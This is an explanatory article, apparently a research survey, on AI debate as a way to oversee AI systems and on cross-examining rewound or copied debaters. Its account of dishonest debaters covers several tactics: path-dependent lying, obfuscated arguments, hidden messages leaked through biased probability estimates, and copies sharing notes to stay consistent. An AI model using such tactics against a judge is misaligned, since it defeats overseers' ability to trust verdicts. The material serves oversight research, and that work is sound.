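# Rewinding, copying and re-questioning AI debaters: what a machine judge can ask that a human institution cannot

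## AI debate and three ways to question a machine debater

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot find or check without help. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, decides which debater is right. Researchers want to use these verdicts to train the debaters. If a false answer usually loses because the opponent exposes it, a system that learns to win should also learn to tell the truth, including on subjects the judge does not understand.

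Courts and scientific journals, like AI debates, set critics against claimants to expose errors. Because AI debaters are programs, the overseer (whoever runs the debate) can question them in ways that human institutions cannot question people. The overseer can return a debater to an earlier moment, question several copies of it that cannot confer, or ask it the same question in altered circumstances. Human institutions, however, have years to find a mistake and many people who look for it independently. Whether questioning can replace time and many checkers depends on how the questioning works and what kind of error it can catch.

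### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the method as a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. The proposal depends on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The researchers left it to experiments to test whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

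"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice may not answer Bali by switching to Hawaii, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and a debater who changes her answer loses. This rule keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for any judge to read, and the debaters follow only the path they think will decide the question.

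*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to present uses of AI. One debater is the author of a large software change, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

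In the 2018 design, neither debater has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Experiments usually assign sides instead, so that an honest debater truthfully defends the better answer and a dishonest debater defends a worse one with whatever arguments might persuade the judge. If the honest debater wins against the best available liar, training debaters to win should favour honesty. Some experiments also give the debaters different tasks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer and another criticises it.

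A dishonest debater can keep its main answer fixed while changing the claims that support it. In *Writeup*, an account of an OpenAI team's work in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people in which a debater used a vague phrase to mean one thing when the opponent attacked the premise and another when the opponent attacked the conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long statement of Google DeepMind's safety plans, calls this pattern path-dependent lying, in which the debater asserts a proposition along one path through the argument and would deny it along another. The judge sees only one path, so it never sees the contradiction. The OpenAI team's remedy was cross-examination, which in debate research means questioning an earlier or isolated copy of a debater and quoting its answer in the debate.

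Another kind of dishonest argument, the obfuscated argument, involves no shifting. It is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a case where both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but only a few of very many steps are bad, and the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being one of them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the condition in terms of computing effort, with finding the flaw taking more computation than either side could feasibly do. Human institutions meet such arguments too, and Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect proofs that passed as correct for years. Institutions rely on time and many checkers to deal with them. A mathematician who finds nothing wrong in a week can leave the proof to colleagues with other methods,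 and a flaw found ten years later still invalidates the proof. A debate has to produce a verdict promptly, and its two debaters may well be copies of one model and so inclined to overlook the same step.

### Three operations on a language model

A language model's answer depends on its weights, its context and chance. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is the text in front of the model, which in a debate includes the instructions, the question and every message so far. Chance enters because at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If w is the weights and c is the context, the answer y is a draw from a probability distribution p(y | c, w). Unless someone has given the model storage, the context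 is its only memory apart from its weights, so an overseer who controls the context controls what the debater remembers.

Rewinding a debater means deleting later messages from its context. Suppose a debate has reached its tenth message and the opponent wants to know what the debater meant in the fourth. The overseer keeps the question and messages one to four, deletes messages five to ten, adds the new query at the end and runs the model. The weights and the text up to the fourth message are unchanged, but the context no longer shows how the debate developed afterwards, including which part of the argument was attacked. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that creating an independent copy by deleting earlier debate messages from the context takes fewer resources than running a second model alongside the first.

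The closest courtroom equivalent to questioning a rewound model is reading a witness the transcript of his earlier testimony when his story has changed. But a transcript contains answers only to the questions asked at the time. If a witness said in March that he stood "near the door", and in June the case turns out to depend on the distance, a lawyer can only ask him how near in June, when he knows what depends on his answer. Barnes and Christiano note that a model, unlike a person, can be saved at the moment of each statement. The rewound model does see the new query, though, and a pointed query may hint at the problem that arises later. An overseer therefore has some reason to ask about several terms at once or to word the query blandly.

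To make isolated copies, the overseer runs the same model several times on the same context and lets no message pass between the runs, so only the random draws differ. If the model has a settled position, nearly all the probability falls on one answer and the copies agree. If it has no settled position, the answers vary. Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong, because all the copies share whatever mistakes and inclinations the weights contain. If random drawing is switched off, so that the model always outputs the most likely text, the overseer should learn no more from ten copies than from one.

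Investigators do something similar when they keep witnesses apart so that they cannot coordinate their accounts. But witnesses stood in different places and remember different things, so honest ones contradict each other, and dishonest ones may have agreed on a story before anyone separated them. An investigator also cannot question a witness a second time without the witness remembering the first. Copies of a model started from the same text have seen exactly the same things, so a contradiction between them cannot come from one having seen something the other did not. However, a second copy brings no new evidence, whereas a second witness may have seen something the first missed, such as a car's number plate.

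To change the context, the overseer keeps the weights fixed, edits one circumstance, replacing c with some c′, and asks the same question again. The edit might change the side the debater defends or the order in which the debaters speak. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used such pairs of runs for measurement. In its consultancy condition, where one model argues to the judge with no opponent, the consultant was assigned the correct answer to each question in one run and the incorrect answer in another. Irving and colleagues had suggested playing each debate twice with the speaking order swapped, to cancel any advantage of going first. Changing the context can also be a way to question a debater. If a debater calls a step in a proof sound when the step helps its side and doubtful when it hurts, the judge learns nothing about the step from the debater's assurance.

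Lawyers approximate this by asking an expert witness whether he would have reached the same conclusion if the other side had hired him. The witness can only predict his own behaviour, and he knows who hired him and has every reason to say yes. A model whose context has been changed doesn't have to predict its own behaviour, because it answers in the altered situation with no record of the original one. However, the edit can change more than the overseer intended, for instance when new wording alters what the question means. Single answers from the two contexts may also differ by chance, so a fair comparison needs several samples from each.

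An overseer can combine these operations freely, for example by rewinding a debater to its fourth message, running ten isolated copies from there, and telling five of them that they are now arguing for the other side.

### The meaning of "between"

Barnes and colleagues illustrate cross-examination with a debate about counting primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, where the debater claims there are five primes, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10".

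Irving and colleagues used prime counting to show how a debate can settle a very large question. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must be wrong. The opponent points to that half, the debater splits it again, and after enough splits the judge only has to test a single number. The procedure requires each half to have definite boundaries. Here the two smaller claims look correct separately, since the first counts three primes (2, 3 and 5) and the second counts two (5 and 7), but both include 5. Whether the error is in the first count, the second or the addition depends on whether "between" includes the endpoints.

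| Where 5 belongs | Primes "between 0 and 5" | Primes "between 5 and 10" | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First range only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second count is one, not two |
| Second range only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first count is two, not three |
| Both ranges | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | Both counts hold, but their sum counts 5 twice |
| Neither range | 2, 3 | 7 | Both counts are one too high |

The argument fails on every reading, but a debater who can wait for the objection before choosing a reading can avoid refutation each time. The debater says that 5 belongs to the second range when the opponent attacks the second count, and that it belongs only to the first range when the opponent attacks the addition.

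Cross-examination prevents the dishonest debater from choosing what its words mean after it hears the objection. The honest debater questions a copy of its opponent taken after the two claims but before any objection, and asks it to restate "between 5 and 10" using the signs for less than, greater than and equal. The copy does not know which claim the honest debater will attack. In the example, it answers that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater objects to the second count, and the judge only has to decide whether the range contains one prime or two. If the copy had included 5 in the second range, a further question about "between 0 and 5" would have shown either that the first count was false or that the opponent had counted 5 twice.

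The copy's answer is now a commitment that the debater has to keep, because its own copies would contradict any change. A dishonest debater might try to avoid committing itself by answering at random, but the honest debater can then put the question to several copies and show the judge two incompatible replies. The dishonest debater might instead refuse to give a definite answer, in which case the honest debater can quote the refusal whenever its opponent later relies on the term. Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

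An ordinary follow-up question would have been enough in the primes example, as Barnes and colleagues concede it would be for any phrase with only two possible meanings. Questioning the earlier copy is useful when an argument contains more vague terms than the judge has time to ask about. Their physics debates quickly reached that point. The phrase "the displacement of the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings, and the answer could depend on which one a debater meant.

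The 2018 proposal includes a small experiment that measures how much commitment helps the honest debater. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. With six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Classifying digits is very different from arguing in words, and the liar committed only to a final answer, which debaters in the full game state anyway. The experiment did not test commitment to details, which cross-examination adds.

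### Who asks the questions

In the OpenAI protocol, the opposing debater asks the questions. This happens outside the main exchange, so it takes none of the judge's time, and the judge reads only the questions and answers that a debater chooses to quote. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) shows the same arrangement, in which Bob, at his second turn, questions a copy of Alice from two moves earlier, and the judge can see her answers.

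In the more permissive formal model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, the debaters and the verifier (the model's name for the judge) may each query independent copies of both debaters.

Google DeepMind's 2025 description gives this power back to the debaters. At any point, a debater may erase its opponent's memory of the current debate, ask whether a proposition is true or false, and bring the answer back into the main exchange, where the opponent is penalized for contradicting it. Taken literally, this rewinds the opponent further than the OpenAI rule, under which the copy still has the text it wrote. A debater with no memory of the debate can still say whether a library function accepts an empty list, but to explain what it meant by a word such as "between", it needs the text of its earlier argument.

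The opponent is a good choice of questioner because it is roughly as capable as the debater under questioning and may know exactly which word that debater is using in two senses, while the judge may not suspect any word in particular. But the OpenAI rules let a debater repeat a question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and show the judge whichever answer it prefers. An honest debater can use this to show a contradiction, but a dishonest one could use it to pick out the only clumsy reply in an otherwise sound set. A judge with its own access to the copies could run the question again and see how often the clumsy reply comes up. Changing the context is the overseer's job in any case, because the overseer assigns the sides.

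In "interactive" debate, the judge questions the debaters in every round. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* left this format out because an earlier study by Khan and colleagues had found that it brought no improvement with a human judge. That finding has little bearing on questioning rewound copies, because debaters in an interactive debate have the whole exchange in their context and can fit each reply to it, which rewinding prevents.

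### What rewinding leaves in place

All of this assumes that the debater's memory is entirely in its context. Rewinding a model does not rewind its stored notes, its tools or the outside world. If the debater has been writing to a file that the earlier copy can open, the copy can read how the debate went and adjust its answers. Two copies that share a notebook, folder or message service are not isolated, even if the overseer keeps their contexts separate.

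Irving and colleagues considered debaters that carry information over from past debates. They argued that this would not change optimal play, because in a zero-sum game a debater does at least as well by treating each debate as separate. Their argument covers successive debates, but not copies of a debater within a single debate, where a shared note would help a lying debater keep its answers consistent across copies.

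An overseer can repair some of this. In the code-review example, suppose the author edits the disputed function at message six. A copy rewound to message four and given access to the repository will find the edited function, and its answer about what the code did at message four will be wrong or suspiciously convenient. Restoring the repository along with the context solves that problem, but it requires keeping a snapshot for every message. Other changes can't be undone by restoring a snapshot. A web search returns today's pages, and an email that the debater sent at message five has already reached its recipient, who may have replied. Irving and colleagues proposed that a system acting in the world should hold one debate for each action, since it can choose the next action only after taking the last one. The first action has therefore already happened by the second debate. The overseer can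 still ask a copy from before that action what it expected the action to do, but if the copy uses a tool to check, it will see the world as it is after the action.

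## What questioning separate copies adds in formal models of debate

Formal models of debate treat each debater as a mathematical function from the text it has received to its next message. A copy rewound to message four therefore behaves exactly as the debater would have at message four, because it has no notes, tools or outside world from which to learn anything more about the debate. Researchers use these models to work out which questions a debate could settle if both debaters played perfectly and only the judge had limited time. They measure this using complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them.

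### PSPACE and NEXP

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. For example, if a game is played on an n-by-n board and lasts at most n² moves, a computer can find out whether the first player can force a win by trying every line of play in turn. It can reuse the same memory for each line, although the search may take longer than the age of the universe.

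NEXP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, roughly 2ⁿ steps. The proof may be 2ⁿ symbols long. For example, a short program can describe a map of 2ⁿ countries by reporting, for any two of them, whether they share a border. The problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the map so that no neighbours match. A finished colouring proves that they are, but for n = 100 it would have more entries than all the world's computers could store. Every PSPACE problem is also in NEXP. Most complexity theorists believe NEXP is larger, though nobody has proved it.

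Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that a judge working in polynomial time can settle any PSPACE problem by listening to two perfect debaters. Debate in that form cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out who ought to win by trying every possible transcript in turn, using only enough memory for one transcript at a time. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP.

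### A computation too large to describe

Their example is a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps. Its state, meaning the full contents of memory at one moment, is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater gives a false final state C. It claims that the memory starts in state A, reaches state B at the halfway point, and ends in state C.

If the states were short, the honest debater could halve the dispute as in the prime-counting example, starting with whichever stretch is faulty, A to B or B to C. A dispute over a computation of 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, would narrow to a single step after forty rounds, and the judge could check that step.

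With large states, the dishonest debater can describe B only loosely, and many exact states fit the description. An ordinary question still works in the first round. Exactly one state follows from A and exactly one leads to C, and they differ in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1). The honest debater asks for that bit and attacks whichever half the answer contradicts. But after another round, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all loose descriptions, X, Y and Z. Exponentially many exact versions of Y may fit some version of X, and exponentially many may fit some version of Z, even if none fits both. The dishonest debater can then supply a Y that follows from X if the honest debater attacks the first half, or a Y that leads to Z if the honest debater attacks the second, and no manageable number of ordinary questions will find the flaw.

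Cross-examination lets the honest debater question copies of the opponent as it was at the start of the game. It can ask a copy for bit i of the state at step k, and the copy does not know which part of the computation will be attacked. Suppose that for every bit of every state, the copies give one answer more than half the time. These majority answers form a complete list of states, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on to the end. The dishonest debater has in effect committed itself to this list, although nobody has written it down. Because the final state is false, the list contains at least one wrong step, and the honest debater can find one by binary search.

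The dispute eventually narrows to one step, which changes few enough bits for the judge to read them all. If the dishonest debater gives the same bits as its copies, the judge sees an incorrect step. If it changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks the copies for that bit. Each copy has a better than even chance of contradicting the debater, so ten copies will produce at least one contradiction more than 999 times in 1,000. If the copies split evenly on some bit, the honest debater can show the judge two copies that disagree.

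This computation involves no guessing, but in a NEXP problem the debater also claims that a proof exists, such as a colouring of the giant map. The copies' answers fix the colouring country by country, just as they fixed the states bit by bit. If the colouring is invalid, the honest debater can point to a border with the same colour on both sides.

### What the argument assumes

Barnes and colleagues put the proof in a separate document. One reader found it hard to follow and asked for a version in standard terms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later reported the NEXP result as established in their review of earlier work. The result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, which can check a list of 2ⁿ states and find the wrong step. If their computing power is limited, both debaters may fail to find it.

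The honest debater must also predict how the opponent's copies would answer, because the list has too many entries to ask about them all and it can put only the decisive questions to the copies. Barnes and colleagues justify assuming it can do this by saying that the two debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows. A reader objected that two copies of one player, each racing to solve its own puzzle, would learn little about the other's. A reply suggested building both debaters on a single model, so that they share internal calculations as well as weights, but acknowledged that such details were uncertain. If the prediction fails, the copies' answers still commit the dishonest debater to a list of states, but the honest debater doesn't know which entries to challenge.

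Finally, the formal model assumes that the honest debater never makes a mistake. If an honest language model got a question wrong once in a hundred tries, an opponent who used the ten or so attempts that the OpenAI rules allow would get a wrong reply to quote almost 10% of the time, and could try again with another question. A judge who treats every contradiction as proof of lying would then punish honest debaters too.

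### Provers who cannot talk to each other

Complexity theorists had already found the same jump from PSPACE to NEXP in a setting without an opponent. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited time that a statement is true. With one prover, the verifier can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs, in which two or more provers may agree on a strategy in advance but cannot communicate once the questions begin. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that a verifier with two such provers can settle exactly the problems in NEXP.

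Separation matters because a single prover who hears about both sides of a border on the map can always name two different colours, whether or not a valid colouring exists. Two separated provers each hear the name of only one country. The verifier sometimes asks them about neighbours, and sometimes asks both about the same country to check that they are using the same colouring. Neither prover knows what the other has heard, so each answer can depend only on the country named. In effect, the provers have to settle on a colouring before the questions start, and if the map has no valid colouring, theirs must break the rules somewhere. Isolated copies of a debater are in the same position, because their shared weights are like a strategy agreed in advance that they cannot adjust to each other's questions.

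The two settings find the error differently. A bad colouring of 2ⁿ countries might have a single faulty border, which random questions would almost never find. Babai and his co-authors solved this by making the provers encode their answers as values of a polynomial, which spreads an error so widely that a few random questions are likely to expose it. Debate doesn't need this encoding because the opponent names the faulty border.

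An opponent is also useful where the encoding fails. The encoding requires an exact mathematical definition of the task, but many tasks people want AI systems to do depend on human judgement, which has no formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about the power of interactive proofs become false once a computation can consult a black box, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. They show that such a computation can still be checked with competing provers.

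### Checking one step of a long task

In their 2023 model, a task is a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, some of which ask for a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. Debater A claims that the final answer is yes, and debater B disputes it. Besides access to isolated copies, the definition of debate with cross-examination lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript. The protocol for tasks with fixed, predictable judgements has three steps:

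1. A writes out the whole computation, one entry per step.
2. B names a step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that one step. If it is correct A wins, and otherwise B wins.

If the answer is yes, A can write out the true computation, and B has no faulty step to point to. If the answer is no, any computation A writes out that ends in yes contains at least one wrong step, and B can find one by carrying out the instructions itself.

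The theorem gives three bounds on the resources this protocol uses. The table compares them with the bounds for the same researchers' protocol without cross-examination. O(f) means at most some fixed multiple of f as the task grows. S is the amount of memory the task uses, and l is the length of a question to the human.

| Protocol | Each debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
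| Without cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| With cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |

Each debater carries out the task about once, and log T accounts for keeping track of its place, since recording a position among a million steps takes about 20 bits. The judge reads at most about l entries and needs an address for each. O(1) means that the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task, and in this protocol it is at most one. Without cross-examination, the debaters halve the computation as before, and the judge has to read a full memory state in every round. For a task with a million steps, 100,000 bits of memory and human questions of 1,000 bits, cross-examination reduces the judge's work from about two million units to about 20,000, ignoring constant factors.

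The judge never questions a copy in this protocol. A commits itself by writing everything down, which is possible because T is small enough, and the saving comes from letting the judge choose which parts to read. In the OpenAI example, copies are essential because no debater could write out 2ⁿ states.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do use copies in a second protocol, for human judgements that vary from person to person. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, A estimates a 3/4 chance that a human would find a clear flaw in one study. If B accepts the estimate, the debaters draw a random number to decide whether the study counts as flawed. A gets a number between 0 and 1 from a copy of B, and B gets one from a copy of A. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. For example, 0.80 and 0.35 add up to 1.15, which becomes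 0.15, and the study counts as flawed because 0.15 is below 0.75. Neither debater can rig the draw, because the result is random as long as one of the two numbers is. If B rejects the estimate, the judge asks human raters, and A loses if the share who see a flaw is too far from 3/4.

The theorem for this protocol includes a number K that measures how strongly small shifts in human judgement affect the final answer. For K = 1, the formula requires the judge to sample about 20 million human judgements to settle one disputed step, because the judge has to detect errors as small as one part in 600. The number of samples doesn't grow with the task, but it can still be enormous, although a tighter proof could probably reduce it. The researchers verified a version of the theorem with slightly different constants in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

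Both 2023 theorems cover only tasks that a person with enough patience could check in full. They also assume that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are correct by definition. Outside these limits, a dishonest debater may still win with an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their 2025 protocol.

### Two challenges after the same first message

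Cryptography offers an exact example of what rewinding can reveal, though it is only an analogy for debate. In an identification scheme that Claus Schnorr published in 1989, a prover shows that it knows a secret number without revealing it. A version with very small numbers uses powers of 2, each replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, these remainders repeat every eleven steps, so exponents can be replaced by their remainders after division by 11.

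The prover's secret is x = 4, and everyone knows the value 2⁴ = 16. The prover picks a random number r = 7, computes 2⁷ = 128, and sends 13, the remainder after division by 23. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, and the prover answers with s = r + cx. For c = 2, this is 7 + 8 = 15, or 4 after division by 11. The verifier checks that 2⁴ and 13 × 16² leave the same remainder after division by 23, and both leave 16. This one exchange doesn't reveal x, because for every possible x, some r would have produced the same answer. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can recover x from the public value or r from the first message.

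Now rewind the prover to the moment after its first message and send the challenge 5 instead. The answer is 7 + 20 = 27, which leaves 5. Anyone holding both answers has two equations with the same hidden r:

- r + 2x = 4
- r + 5x = 5

Subtracting gives 3x = 1, so x = 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. A prover that can answer two different challenges after the same first message must therefore know the secret. Cryptographers rewind provers only in proofs that the scheme is sound. A real verifier cannot rewind the prover, because a real prover picks a new r each time.

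In Schnorr's scheme, the verifier can confirm each answer with an equation, and both answers contain the same two unknowns, so subtraction isolates the secret. Answers in ordinary language can't be combined this way. If one copy of a debater says that a bridge cable failed from corrosion and another says from overloading, the judge learns that the debater has no settled account, but not which answer is right, or whether either is. A language model may also have no equivalent of r, the value that Schnorr's prover fixes before the challenge. When the model writes an ambiguous word, it may not have settled on a particular meaning, in which case a rewound copy has nothing definite to reveal.

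### A game that may never settle

A dishonest debater under cross-examination needs its copies to agree with each other, because the honest debater will quote any contradiction. It also needs their answers to be unpredictable, because an honest debater that can predict them can work out which half of the argument to attack. These aims conflict, and Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game with such incentives has no equilibrium, meaning that for every pair of strategies, at least one side would gain by switching.

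They illustrated the problem with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, teammates must choose the same move or lose, and teams cannot coordinate in secret. A team that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors. If teammates each choose a move at random with equal probability, their team is unpredictable, but they match only a third of the time. Changing the probabilities doesn't help, because for any random mixture some fixed move wins more often than it loses.

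This depends on teammates changing their strategy together. If each player could change only its own behaviour, uniform random play would be an equilibrium, since no player could improve its chance of matching a teammate who plays at random. But copies of a model share their weights, so training changes all of them at once. Barnes and colleagues feared that this could make training strange or unstable. The problem would disappear on questions where honesty guarantees a win, because a dishonest debater would have no better strategy to switch to. It remains on questions where neither side has a sure win, which may be common with imperfect debaters and judges. Whether it appears in practice depends on how models respond to training.

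### Hidden messages and fallible judges

A debate can produce a correct verdict and still affect the judge in other ways. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, using evidence chosen to make that case that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge never asked what caused the damage, but the choice of evidence may affect what it believes about the cause.

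They proved a version of this for the 2023 protocol, in which debaters estimate human judgements. Debater A conveys a hidden fact, such as yes or no, by shifting each of its probability estimates slightly up for yes or down for no. If each shift is small enough, A's chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within about 1.3 percentage points of its normal value. The information leaked to the judge still grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of rounds, until it approaches all the information in the hidden fact. (The paper's discussion gives ΔT at one point, but the theorem and its proof give Δ²T.) The result assumes that the judge is initially uncertain about the hidden fact and that no step in the task is almost certain to go one way.

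The leak can be very slow. With K = 1, the safe limit on the shift is 1/2,400, and at that limit Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The theorem gives a minimum, however, so the real leak may be faster. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a run of W recent estimates for leaning consistently in one direction. A debater that keeps shifting by at least 1/(d√W), where d is about 150K, then wins with a probability of at most 1/150. This catches shifts below the safe limit only if W exceeds 256, and the judge must collect a separate sample of human judgements for every step in the run. The copies in this protocol only supply random numbers, so the result does not show whether questioning them about their arguments would expose the hidden message.

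All these models also assume that the judge carries out its check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop that assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which models one AI prover and one human judge, without copies or rewinding. The judge puts a series of checks to the prover, rejects the claim at the first failure, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Suppose each check, done properly, would catch a false claim half the time, and the human does it properly 95% of the time. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. The probability that it passes five checks is at most 0.525⁵, or about 4%, and the researchers proved that this limit holds however the prover adapts its answers. But the theorem guarantees that a true claim is accepted only if the human does all five checks properly, and the chance of that is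 0.95⁵, or about 77%, even if the prover answers perfectly. An overseer who questions more copies of an honest debater faces the same trade-off, since every extra question gives the debater or the judge another chance to make a mistake.

The guarantee depends on knowing how likely each check is to catch a false claim. In the main example, an organiser checks a conference schedule by drawing one requirement at random each time, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. If one requirement out of 100 fails, each draw has a 1% chance of finding it. The organiser would need 299 draws in a row to pass to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, which is more work than checking all 100 requirements once. A debate opponent who had found the failed requirement could point the organiser to it.

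Zhang and colleagues also worked out when several small checks are better than one large one. In their example, a person verifies the product of two matrices either by multiplying them out or by doing five quick randomized tests that together take the same effort. The bound on the chance of accepting a wrong product is 6.2% for the full multiplication and 3.3% for the five tests, so only the tests meet a 5% target. These figures depend on assumed values for how mentally demanding each task is. Halving the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication lowers its bound to 3.4%, which also meets the target.

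## Why questioning may not find a flaw that neither debater can locate

A debater can point the judge to a flaw in an opponent's argument only after finding it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that people arguing for false answers could often build obfuscated arguments, whose flaw their opponents could not find. The debate protocol already included cross-examination, which had dealt with debaters who changed what their words meant. Debaters also had to set out their claims in a fixed structure, which made evasion harder, and they gave up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next, so that a dishonest debater could not return to the same claim forever. None of these rules helped against obfuscated arguments. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. According to *An Approach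 to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the opponent can do no better than guess at random where the false claim is.

### An argument about prime factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Both know that it does, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The honest debater reports the result of such a test and proves the test reliable in two steps, first that a certain lemma is true and then that the lemma implies the test never classifies a prime number as composite.

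The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues in two steps that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the debater has chosen X so that each seems equally likely to be the false one. If the honest debater could always tell which side of X to attack, it could keep narrowing the range and would have a factor after about a thousand rounds. It can't, because factoring such a number is far too hard. Cross-examination doesn't help, because every copy of either debater, answering sincerely, would give about a 50% chance that a factor lies below X.

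The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it contains a mistake nobody can locate. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who alleges an error without locating it. Any step the judge checks will always be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it has none. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference. They did not follow the reasoning that had led a debater to its belief, but honest arguments often don't either, because an expert who relies on intuition has to replace it with explicit steps that a judge can follow.

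Obfuscated arguments may also be easy to make. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. The debater doesn't need to know which. It can split each claim again with a new statement of the same kind, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false, each with a 1/4 chance of being the false one. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and only one is false. In ordinary language, the debater also has to choose statements that sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes has since said that the method may not work for every false claim, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a short account of a protocol designed to resist such arguments.

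### Arguments short enough to write out

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial work, rather than the unlimited work assumed in the NEXP result, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, called MA.

MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin can compute anything but may lie, and he gives Arthur a single written proof. Arthur is limited to polynomial time and may toss coins to decide what to check. A problem is in MA if, whenever the answer is yes, some proof convinces Arthur with high probability, and whenever the answer is no, he rejects every proof with high probability. The proof must have polynomial length so that Arthur can read it, which rules out a colouring of the giant map.

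In debate, the judge can therefore trust a conclusion if the debaters could write out the whole argument for it in steps the judge understands. A reader suggested that both debaters do this before the debate, so that the honest one could quote any unsupported passage. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, this would work and is close to how debate might run in practice, but it gives up the original hope of judging arguments too long to write down. If the debaters can write everything out, the overseer could instead train a model to imitate a human checker and have it read every step, without an elaborate debate.

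The restriction matters because experts know many things that they can't prove to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could support in a reasonable time with an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. A language model may likewise have learned concepts that let it answer quickly but don't help it find the error in an argument built from other concepts.

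### A hundred steps and one flaw

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right for its conclusion to follow. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that exactly one step is wrong, but neither has any idea which. A judge who checks 10 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and needs to check 95 for a 95% chance.

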